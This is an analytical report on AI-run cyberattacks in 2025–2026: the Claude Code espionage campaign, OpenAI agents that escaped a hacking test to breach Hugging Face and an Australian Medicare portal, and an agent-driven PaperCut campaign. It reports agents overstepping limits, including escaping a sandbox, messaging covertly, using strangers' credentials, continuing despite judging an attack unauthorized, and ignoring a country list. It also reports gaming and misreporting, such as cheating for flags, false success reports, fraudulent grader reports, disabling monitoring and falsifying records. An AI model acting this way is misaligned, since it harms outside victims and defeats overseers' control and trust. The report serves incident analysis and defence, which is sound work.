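Most of the evidence for attributing the campaign to China is not public. Graham cited the group's choice of targets, the infrastructure it used to hide its connections, and working hours that matched the Chinese office day, including lunch breaks and national holidays. The hours are weak evidence on their own, since several other countries share China's time zone and anyone can imitate a schedule. The infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not described it in detail. SC Media noted that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the finding, and a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the US of using cybersecurity to smear China. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* attributes the operation to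 an actor with a "likely China nexus", but this is not independent confirmation because its technique notes cite Anthropic's own report.

It is not obvious why Chinese spies would use an American company's model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state group could have built something in-house, and suggested that the hackers wanted Washington to notice them. Graham's simpler explanation was that Claude was good at coding and at working as an agent. If Saade is right, the campaign was partly a demonstration, and is weak evidence of how often states use American models when they want to stay hidden. Neither explanation changes the evidence about Claude's role, since the operation would have been just as autonomous if criminals or another country had run it.

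### What model developers can and cannot see

Anthropic discovered the campaign by monitoring its customers' accounts, where it could read both the operators' instructions and the model's replies. The instructions show what the operators wanted and where they stepped in, and the replies include the model's false reports of success. Account monitoring is therefore one of the few indicators that can directly show whether a person or a model chose a step.

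Detection by the model's developer is only a coincident indicator, but it can still help victims. Graham testified that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of its first confirmed offensive activity, then closed the accounts and notified the affected organisations. When a congressman asked why detection took that long, Graham answered that the group had worked hard to hide its origin and purpose. Detection can also produce false alarms, because companies hire security testers to attack them, and those testers ask a model for the same things that criminals do. The conversation alone may not show whether the target has agreed to the attack, so a developer may have to contact the target to find out.

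Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Only 54 of them (6.5%) used a model to move through a network after a break-in, and this behaviour was the strongest marker of a high-risk account. The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more. An alarm based on that number would have flagged those accounts and been little help in identifying GTG-1002. GTG-1002 stood out because Claude linked the stages of the attack together, a behaviour that has no entry in MITRE's catalogue.

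Over the same year, the share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half to 56% in the second. The rise looks like a leading indicator of more serious attacks, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of it. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify the activity.

The largest blind spot is activity on other models, especially open-weight ones. The Wall Street Journal noted that hackers often use open-source AI, partly because it is free. As developers get better at catching misuse, careful attackers have more reason to switch to other models, so developers could find fewer cases even as attacks increase.

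Stolen accounts create another gap. Companies that build products on Claude connect to it with API keys, which work like passwords and determine who is billed. An attacker who steals a key uses Claude at the owner's expense, and the activity appears under the owner's name. In spring 2026, an activist attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys.

Even when a developer finds an operation, the public learns of it only if the company decides to publish. Anthropic waited about two months to disclose GTG-1002. SC Media suggested legitimate reasons for the delay, such as coordinating with victims. But a company's decision to publish can also depend on whether the case embarrasses or flatters it.

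### Misuse reports from 2024 to 2026

Despite these gaps, the reports show the model's part in attacks growing over time. Microsoft and OpenAI published the first findings together on February 14, 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft, OpenAI release new research on state-backed hackers’ use of AI models* (2024). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) concluded that its models offered attackers "only limited, incremental capabilities". OpenAI had closed accounts linked to five groups, two tied to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used its models to look up public information, translate, find errors in code and do basic programming. Microsoft's account, summarised by SecureWorld (2024), also listed deceptive messages and attempts to avoid detection. In every case a person decided what to do with the model's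 answer.

In March 2025, attackers were still mostly using models as advisers. Klein told CyberScoop that they were copying text out of chatbot conversations to build malware and phishing messages. After Anthropic released Claude Code, they began using it to write scripts faster.

The next step came when a criminal used Claude Code to steal data and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), published that August, describes attacks on at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude helped to break into networks, chose which data to take and studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand. Some demands exceeded $500,000. In its full report (2025), Anthropic tracks the criminal as GTG-2002 and calls the method "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", in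 which people have a model write software from loose instructions.

Anthropic's description of the earlier "vibe hacking" case changed within three months. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Klein saying in August that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November, to explain what was new about GTG-1002, the company wrote that humans had "remained very much in the loop" in the earlier case. An analyst who relied on the August quotation would have dated the first autonomous operation to summer 2025, but the November report doesn't support that date. A list of the steps that a person had to approve would be more informative than either phrase.

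The extortion case was nonetheless the best public warning of the espionage campaign. It showed a commercial agent working inside real victims' networks, and Anthropic published it shortly before the first known activity of GTG-1002. Anthropic had identified the case in June, so the company had two to three months' notice and everyone else had a few weeks at most. The case gave warning of the method, but nothing in it pointed to a Chinese state group or to the organisations it would attack.

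By 2026, some agents were working with much less supervision. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* dates its release to September 10. Of the six groups in the section on cyber operations, three ran agents largely alone, for hours or days at a time:

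- **GTG-50014**, suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters. In one theft, agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours.
- **GTG-50020**, a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The criminal was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed.
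- **GTG-50029**, the French-speaking activist who used stolen keys. The activist tracked 42 targets and got inside at least 14 of them.

Two more groups let parts of their operations run unattended. GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators, had 13 agents collecting public documents on a schedule. GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used scheduled jobs to renew stolen access and copy victims' cloud files, though a person in that group still chose each target.

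Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so the three-in-six proportion does not show how common such operations are. One group, GTG-50020, worked in both ways, running one set of agents under a person's direction and another without supervision. In all these cases, people kept control of the decisions they cared about most, such as which targets to choose and how to make money from the results. Several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step, so more autonomy did not always mean more damage.

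Two of the obstacles from 2025 were now smaller. GTG-50020's software re-tested its agents' findings to see whether the access worked, and GTG-50029 had agents check findings from different models, which reduces the need for a person to catch invented results. Both used publicly available attack frameworks, so they could skip much of the building that Klein had called the hardest part. Anthropic also addressed one complaint about its earlier report by publishing technical indicators for several of the groups.

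Anthropic discovered the GTG-1002 campaign in mid-September 2025, no more than two weeks after the first confirmed attacks, and published its report on November 13. Those attacks therefore began in about the first half of September, about eight to ten weeks before the report.

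## OpenAI's agents that broke into outside systems, summer 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", but the company could not identify the attacker. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. They had escaped from an internal test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

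### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. An agent shows it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had left out many of its public products' safeguards so that it could measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service that was connected to the internet.

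From July 8, agents found ways to reach the internet through that service. They also used it to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Some were stuck on their tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. On July 10, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them with the others.

By July 13, agents had combined these credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access in several parts of the network in under 13 hours. An unreleased research model, trained to be highly persistent, carried out most of the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which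 OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating in other ways, but some had read that the test also checks how an agent found the flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. It then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents ran on the open-weight model GLM-5.2 because the commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused to process real attack data. The company correctly concluded that an AI agent had carried out the attack, but it could not tell which model was involved or who was running it. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

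OpenAI did not realise at first that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on July 19 led its staff to agents that were breaking into OpenAI's internal systems, separately from the Hugging Face breach. While investigating, the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed on July 20 that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

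OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is accurate for the July 19 alert, but Hugging Face had already found and disclosed the break-in to its own systems. The two companies' records match, so this case is much better corroborated than the espionage campaign run through Claude Code, for which the public has only Anthropic's account.

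OpenAI called the intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident" and later a "warning shot". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called it "possibly the first of its kind". He also said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### The Medicare data portal

Three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government system without anyone noticing. OpenAI had asked it to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that such tasks train models to find and analyse public information.

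The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Early on June 19, Australian time, it got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures on the country's public health insurance. It ran commands there, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

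The official accounts differ on how serious this was. In its first email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, OpenAI said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). OpenAI later listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. In Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and denied that the system had been compromised, which is hard to reconcile with an outsider running commands on it.

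The government didn't learn of the breach until September, mostly because OpenAI was slow to find and report it. The company began reviewing its earlier training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident and had documented the Medicare case by August 12. On September 10, it emailed a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public. Staff opened the message the next afternoon during a daily check of the inbox, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

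Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 23, about 14 weeks after it happened. The agent's activity went undiscovered for nearly eight weeks. OpenAI then knew about it for four weeks before telling the agency, and the government made it public about two weeks later. Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the intrusion and its response.

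### The 19 published cases

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set up a public page listing cases in which its agents had misbehaved. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents involving financial, medical, and government* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the page had 19 entries by October 16. The earliest incident dates from January and the latest from October 6, but most, including the Medicare breach, happened in May or June. OpenAI typically discovered the incidents late. The four newest entries all describe events in June, and OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September. The Hugging Face intrusion became public much faster because the victim noticed it.

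The Hugging Face and Medicare cases were among the more serious. On October 6, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would disclose more incidents but that none were as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*).

Only some of the 19 cases are intrusions, because the list covers any behaviour that OpenAI had not authorised and would not have wanted. In one that closely resembles the Medicare breach, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports but did not break into anything.

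The publication dates are also misleading. OpenAI released six reports on September 17 and four more in mid-October. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the September reports as the first under a new disclosure framework. Most of the misbehaviour had happened months earlier and OpenAI was finding it in old records, so plotting the cases by publication date would show a surge in autumn.

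### Whether an unintended intrusion counts

Both break-ins were autonomous, because no person approved the agents' steps. They also happened "in the wild", though this is less obvious because the agents were being trained or tested at the time. That condition excludes tests in order to rule out attacks on practice networks whose owners have agreed to them. Hugging Face and the Australian government had not agreed to be attacked, and their servers were not part of OpenAI's exercises.

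The best argument for counting these cases is that intent made no difference to what happened on the victim's network. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and call in forensic specialists before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. If intent were required, the company could not have classified the intrusion on July 16. The agents also did more on their own than those in the deliberate attacks reported earlier. They picked the victim themselves, whereas people did so in the Claude Code campaign and apparently in the JADEPUFFER ransomware attack. They also found new flaws, which JADEPUFFER's agent did not.

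The argument for a separate category is that accidents and attacks have different causes, so one is a poor guide to the other. The blogger Willison (2026) puts the Hugging Face case under "accidental cyberattacks". How often such accidents happen depends on how developers run their tests. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access during training and evaluation, which could make them much rarer without hindering criminals. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software of its public product could make the models over 100 times less prone to compromise outside infrastructure. Few criminals have an unreleased model and as much computing power as OpenAI gave its agents.

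The word "accident" only partly fits, however. No person meant to attack Hugging Face, but the agents planned the break-in, and some of their written reasoning addressed whether it was allowed. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Another stopped over a similar concern, then resumed when a different agent posted a go-ahead. Some refused to take part. This behavior is unlike that of a faulty script, but it does not settle whether an agent can have intent in the legal sense.

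The choice of rule changes which case came first.

| Rule | Earliest reported case | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A person may approve some of the steps | Espionage campaign run through Claude Code | September 2025 |
| Agents run unsupervised and somebody intends the attack | Activist's campaign against European political organisations, if running "largely alone" is enough | Spring 2026 |
| The same, with a stricter reading of "unsupervised" | JADEPUFFER | Public by July 6, 2026 |
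| Intent is not required, and using a stranger's exposed credentials counts | OpenAI agents' use of Hugging Face accounts | May 2026 |
| Intent is not required, but the agent must get past a system's defences | Medicare portal | June 19, 2026 |

Dropping the intent requirement therefore changes the date of the first unsupervised operation by a few weeks at most, but it also changes who was responsible. These dates may still change, because Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing. Whichever rule is used, the Hugging Face case is good evidence of what agents can do to a company that monitors its network, something that tests on laboratory ranges had not measured.

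### Warnings in OpenAI's own records

OpenAI had several warnings before July. On May 8, an agent that needed online files for a spreadsheet task tried and failed to get around the block on its internet access. By May 26, other agents had succeeded after exchanging messages through the internal software service. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet use, about three weeks before the Medicare breach and more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

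On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the software service to exchange messages and move through the network. The responders nevertheless advised that the test could continue. In early July, the agents' heavy activity knocked the service offline. The managers handling the outage did not understand the significance of the messages. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

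Some of these signals were stronger evidence than others. Agents in a hacking test can be expected to scan networks, so a scan alone is weak evidence. Internet access in a run that should have none is much harder to explain innocently. The most specific sign was in the May records, which OpenAI pieced together later. On May 13, an agent used a stranger's exposed credentials to search Hugging Face for a file, and on May 26 other agents used six more to create a repository there. Agents were thus already using other people's accounts at the company they broke into in July, although OpenAI found no evidence linking the May 26 activity to that intrusion.

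The difficulty of the tasks was another clue. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

*(0.93 / 0.22) / (0.07 / 0.78) ≈ 47*

OpenAI could have identified these tasks before the July tests and removed them or watched them more closely. It also had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

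Internal logs are thus a promising leading indicator, but only if somebody reads them and reports what they find. They can also become less reliable as agents improve. During the July events, agents obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and in October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. OpenAI says it found attempts to falsify records in the Hugging Face case, but that they did not affect the logs its monitors use.

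Outsiders could see almost none of this. The victims had no access to OpenAI's records, and Services Australia learned of its breach from an email. Developers' reports on new models gave the public a more general warning. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's reports, 13 of them involving Mythos Preview. It also includes three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. METR cautions that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents. The developers' reports suggested that an escape somewhere was more likely, but Hugging Face and the Australian government could not have predicted from them that their own systems would be affected.

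### Disputes over disclosure

A duty to report near misses would have been the most direct way to get OpenAI's early signals to outsiders. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, defines incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm". Under that definition, the forbidden internet access in May would arguably have been reportable before any outside system was damaged. A duty limited to actual harm would not have applied until the intrusions happened, and in the Medicare case OpenAI did not know for nearly eight weeks that there was anything to report.

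OpenAI has proposed working with Australia on how developers and governments should identify and disclose such behaviour, "whether malicious or unintentional". An Australian taskforce is examining whether the Medicare breach was illegal and whether existing laws are adequate. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and of making deceptive promises about safety. The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging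 Face hack "entirely foreseeable".

The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta described the intrusion as one of "80 known incidents", over four times the number listed on OpenAI's page a month earlier. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to its published technical reports and its new framework for identifying misbehaviour.

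Bonta's complaint cites some of OpenAI's own disclosures, which could make other developers more reluctant to publish theirs voluntarily. Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. A legal duty for every developer to disclose incidents would reduce the advantage of staying silent, but companies would still have to find the incidents in their records.

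The main Hugging Face intrusion took place on July 11–13, 2026. Hugging Face discovered it that week and published its account on July 16. OpenAI identified its agents' role on July 20 and announced it the next day. The Medicare breach took place on June 19. OpenAI had discovered it by August 12, and the Australian government made it public on September 23.

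## The PaperCut attacks, August and September 2026

PaperCut is a program that schools, companies and governments use to manage their printers. Between August 31 and September 2, 2026, an attacker used AI agents to break into at least 440 servers running it. GreyNoise, which had been watching one of the attacker's machines since July, describes a likely Russian-speaking operator directing hundreds of agents. The public record is unusually detailed because the attacker left working files on a publicly accessible server.

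### From the fix to the first victim

Attackers were exploiting PaperCut before this campaign began. *PaperCut warns of hackers using printer management software flaw in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that a university's security team gave PaperCut the information it used to reproduce the problem and develop a fix. PaperCut warned its customers on August 27 about what turned out to be two flaws, which attackers combined to run their own code on a server without a password. Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* dates the first emergency patches to 16:10 UTC on August 27 (02:10 on August 28 in eastern Australia). PaperCut soon issued a second patch because the first could be bypassed, according to SecurityWeek's *PaperCut Exploitation Escalates to Active Intrusions*.

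The earlier attackers had exploited the flaws as zero-days. The AI-run campaign started four days after the first fix, when the flaws were already known, and worked from a comparison of the patched and unpatched software. GreyNoise reconstructed the sequence of events, with times in UTC.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| Early July | The attacker's server attacks products from other companies, including Citrix and SonicWall |
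| August 27 | PaperCut discloses the attacks |
| August 31, 14:44 | The attacker downloads PaperCut's advisory and copies of the software from before and after the fix |
| August 31, 15:54 | Comparison of the two versions and work on exploits |
| August 31, 16:04 | The operator is asked for permission to continue |
| August 31, 16:09 | A newly written scanning tool finds 462 possible targets |
| August 31, 16:35 | The attacker builds a private practice network with a vulnerable PaperCut server |
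| August 31, 18:39 | First break-in at a real victim, in Australia |
| August 31, 21:00 | Full control of that victim's network |
| September 1, 08:30 | Agents launch the mass campaign through a second machine |
| September 1, 23:12 | Last break-in of the day, with more than 223 servers compromised |
| September 2, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

The attacker started work on August 31 and went from an empty workspace to the first victim in three hours and 55 minutes. The US agency CISA added the flaws to its list of those known to be under attack the same day. Owners who had installed working patches over the weekend before were safe, but they had only about four days to do so.

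### How much the attacker gained

GreyNoise traced the 440 servers to 395 named organisations in 48 countries, but could not identify some of the victims. Education accounted for 204 of the servers and the United States for 98, probably because PaperCut has many customers there. The attacker collected credentials from 280 servers (64%), and on 147 (33%) these included secrets held by the operating system or the wider network.

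Full control was much rarer. GreyNoise counted 12 organisations where the attacker became a domain administrator, a role that can control the accounts and computers on a company's Windows network. This took between five and 144 minutes from the break-in, and seven minutes at an American high school. The figure of 12 is a poor measure of what the agents could have done, because the attacker did not follow up on every victim straight away. Ordinary defences also helped, and in at least one case a Cloudflare web firewall stopped the attack.

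GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker meant to sell the access to other criminals or use it for theft or ransomware.

The number that attracted most attention was 11 organisations in 26 seconds, but that pace lasted only for the opening burst. The attacker had broken into 78 organisations by the end of the first hour, so the average gap between new victims after the burst was

*(3,600 − 26) / (78 − 11) ≈ 53 seconds*

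Over the rest of that day the rate fell to roughly 11 servers an hour, probably because the easiest targets were already compromised and the remaining machines needed repeated attempts.

### Which figures come from the attacker's files

The July observations came from GreyNoise's own sensors. Most of the later timeline must come from the attacker's records, since no outside sensor could have detected activity on a private practice network. The victim totals also seem to come largely from such records.

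Two other companies examined the exposed files. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, dated September 9, describes notes, code and target lists that its researchers found after stopping an attack on a PaperCut server. *Inside a PaperCut Attacker’s AI Toolkit*, which the security company Hunt.io published on October 15, covers three open directories on the same machine. It reports 2,165 logged attempts and only five confirmed interactive sessions, in which the attacker had live control of a victim's computer. There could still have been hundreds of break-ins, because an attacker can run a command and steal a password without opening an interactive session.

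The records contain mistakes. Blackpoint found that one of the attacker's checks reported success before a connection had opened, an error the project later corrected. GreyNoise's timeline also conflicts with its table of results by country. The timeline includes full control of the first Australian victim's network, but the table shows no such case in Australia.

Blackpoint found that 517 targets entered the attack software on September 1, and it found a list of 291 failures with the same date. If both belong to the same run, 226 targets are not on the failure list, which is close to GreyNoise's count of more than 223 compromised servers. The match may be partly luck, because in 60 of the 291 failures the attacker's code did run and only a later step failed. GreyNoise would probably count those as break-ins.

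There is less evidence from victims, but it is more independent. *PaperCut Flaws Exploited in Attacks on U.S. and European Schools* (Paganini, 2026) summarises what the security company Arctic Wolf saw in attacks on schools and other education organisations. The attackers created an account with the same distinctive name that GreyNoise lists and used the same credential-stealing tool. The break-ins are therefore well established, but the exact total depends on how well GreyNoise interpreted the attacker's records.

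### What the operator, the agents and the scripts did

The operator supplied much of what the agents used, including access to an internet scanning service, publicly available hacking tools and a list of countries to avoid left over from earlier campaigns. The server also held standing instructions for the agents. Blackpoint found a program that lets agents keep a memory between sessions and another for coordinating their work.

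The recovered notes show the operator stepping in at several points. Some read as if an assistant had written them while working for a "user". One mentions a collection of material that the user had requested, and another records that the user had interrupted a long scan. GreyNoise's published timeline also records the request for permission at 16:04 on August 31, the only such request among its 25 events. The next recorded step came less than five minutes later, so somebody presumably agreed.

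The agents seem to have done most of the engineering. After the interrupted scan, the notes described how to reduce the work in the next one by first checking whether a machine was running PaperCut. The 291 failures were sorted by cause, and those in which the code had run were divided again so that machines with the wrong operating system would be handled differently from those that had refused permission. When parallel attacks began to interfere with one another, a change to the code fixed the problem. The project also adopted a ready-made exploit from Metasploit when its own proved unreliable. GreyNoise records another bug that was found and fixed automatically on the afternoon of September 1.

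Blackpoint's researchers say they could not identify the model behind every change or show that every decision was autonomous. A person might have suggested some of the fixes.

Ordinary scripts carried out the repetitive work. One could attack 200 targets at a time and retry the failures for up to 100 rounds. Blackpoint calls this part deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always lead to the same actions. GreyNoise refers to "hundreds of AI agents", but its timeline describes hundreds of remote sessions to the second machine when the campaign began, and some or all of those sessions could have belonged to scripts rather than models. The number of agents making decisions at any moment could therefore have been much smaller. The distinction between scripts and agents matters little for whether the operation was autonomous, since an agent that writes a script and decides when to run it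 has still chosen the steps.

### The breach of the attacker's own country list

The list of excluded countries had 28 entries, starting with Russia, China and Hong Kong. It was in use by 19:14 on August 31, more than half a day before the mass campaign began. Even so, GreyNoise's country table lists 20 of the 440 compromised servers, or 4.5%, in eight of the excluded countries. Nine were in South Africa, five in Brazil, and one each in China, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Zimbabwe. In one South African case, the attacker gained full control of the network.

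GreyNoise calls this an example of "Agents Gone Wild" but says the reason is uncertain. An agent may have ignored the list, but there are more mundane explanations. Blackpoint found that a script filtered the targets using a database that matches internet addresses to countries, and such databases contain errors. The attacker also kept merging new targets into the working lists, and some of these may never have gone through the filter.

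Somebody appears to have noticed, because a later project note contains an instruction to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe out of new lists. Those four countries account for 16 of the 20 servers. It is not known whether a person or an agent wrote the note. Either way, the system broke a limit the operator had set, as could be expected when nobody checks each target.

### How autonomous the campaign was

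The published evidence doesn't show a person approving individual break-ins, so the campaign meets the definition of an autonomous cyber operation. The operator still supervised it by setting limits beforehand and sometimes interrupting, which is closer to being "on the loop" than "in the loop". In the espionage campaign run through Claude Code a year earlier, by contrast, an operator had to approve each move from reconnaissance to a real attack.

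Blackpoint states that the campaign is "not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation". Its standard is demanding, since a model would have to discover a zero-day, choose hundreds of targets and compromise them with no human involvement. The use of patch comparison would be enough to fail that standard. The PaperCut campaign also fails the weaker standard of running without people, because the operator was clearly present on August 31. It therefore doesn't conflict with Google's claim in November to have found the first attack with no human in the loop at any stage.

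The main weakness in this classification is that the notes contain only what the agents saved for the next session. An operator could have approved steps in a chat window without the notes showing it. Constant approval is unlikely, because at launch nobody could have reviewed 11 organisations in 26 seconds, but a person could have approved the whole list at once.

### A DeepSeek model inside OpenAI's software

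The agents used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, served only as the harness that ran the model and carried out its commands. Codex's command-line version is open source, and users can connect it to other companies' models.

This pairing removed the kind of monitoring that had exposed the Claude Code campaign. OpenAI can monitor the accounts that use its models, but these requests went to a different model. DeepSeek could have read the instructions only if the attacker used DeepSeek's own service rather than a downloaded copy of the model. American companies' restrictions on their best models also made little difference, because a DeepSeek model was good enough to exploit a known flaw, even though open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by several months.

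The combination can also mislead anyone who counts incidents by product. This campaign would count as both an attack using OpenAI tools and an attack by a DeepSeek model, but the DeepSeek model chose the steps.

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, describes a similar arrangement in a separate case. An attacker used Telegram to give orders to a DeepSeek model running in the Hermes Agent framework. The model searched for targets and their weaknesses, found exploit tools and started attacks without human intervention. The attacker had also set up four other model families, including Qwen and Kimi, and seemed to be comparing them. Attackers who can switch models this easily would lose little if one developer closed their accounts.

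### People and agents attacking the same flaws

Several attackers used the PaperCut flaws at about the same time. Comparing the people with the agents among them is difficult because the reports do not clearly separate the two.

The clearest claim of human activity comes from Jake Knott, head of threat intelligence at the security company WatchTowr. He told SecurityWeek that the attacks had moved from scanning to "hands-on-keyboard interaction from human attackers". His statement appeared shortly after CISA listed the flaws on August 31, around the time the AI campaign was starting. WatchTowr may have been watching a different attacker, and people were very likely behind at least some of the attacks before August 27. But it may also have seen part of the AI campaign and mistaken an agent for a person.

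That mistake would be easy to make. Investigators have long used "hands-on-keyboard" for an intruder who looks around, reacts to what is there and tries something else when a command fails, because the usual alternative was a script that did none of this. Agents also do all of this, so the behaviour still distinguishes people from scripts but no longer from all software.

Arctic Wolf observed attackers running basic system checks, creating a privileged account, searching configuration files for passwords and installing tools to steal credentials. People have attacked networks this way for years, so a victim would have seen nothing in these steps to suggest AI. Paganini's September 5 summary doesn't mention it either. But the shared account name and tool make it likely that at least some of these intrusions were part of the AI campaign.

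Other companies saw attacks that look different. Huntress' *PaperCut Actively Exploited* found exploitation at two customers, where the attacker only gathered information about the system. In eSentire's *PaperCut MF Zero-Day Intrusion*, the attacker installed remote-control software using a tampered Copilot program. Copilot is the name of an AI assistant, but the attacker used the program as a disguise, so its presence is not evidence that a model ran the intrusion. The different tools suggest a different attacker, but they don't show whether that attacker typed the commands by hand.

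### Speed as a sign of automation

A victim could have measured the intruder's speed. In the opening burst, the intruder began stealing credentials within a minute of the break-ins, faster than a person would normally work through an unfamiliar server by hand. That suggests software but, as with the Claude Code campaign, not necessarily a model, because a script is at least as fast.

Slowness is just as hard to interpret. The attacker followed up at some PaperCut victims days after the break-in because it had not got to them sooner. Those victims might have concluded that a person was working through a list.

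The speed at which the attacker's tools changed is more informative. On August 31, the scanning tool was revised twice within eleven minutes of its first version, between runs against real targets. A fixed script cannot rewrite itself, and few programmers work that fast without help. This suggests that a model was writing the code, though a person could still have been directing it. Only someone with access to the attacker's server could see the revisions directly. A victim might infer them if a failed attack returned in corrected form, but most would see only the version that worked.

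A security company that protects several hundred networks can see more of an attack than any single victim can. It could notice the same intruder entering several networks within seconds of each other, and compare how the attack changed between waves. These observations could show that the attack was automated, but the company would need other evidence to establish that an AI model was directing it.

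### Exposed attacker servers as evidence

Attackers often use a simple file server to move tools onto a victim's machine. If they set it up carelessly, anyone who finds the address can list and download everything in the folder. Researchers call this an open directory. Some companies find open directories by scanning the internet, and others by following traces from a victim, as Blackpoint did.

Such a server can hold evidence that is otherwise split between victims and model developers. The PaperCut server held successive versions of the code, reasons for failures, plans for the next session and references to the user's interruptions. This is the best public evidence from any of the attacks so far for judging autonomy.

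It can also help victims while an attack is in progress. GreyNoise worked around the clock with incident response companies to warn the organisations it had identified. Hunt.io passed the victim data it recovered to national response teams in the affected countries. When Hunt.io captured the files, the attacker could still use live connections to reach the internal networks of 45 targets.

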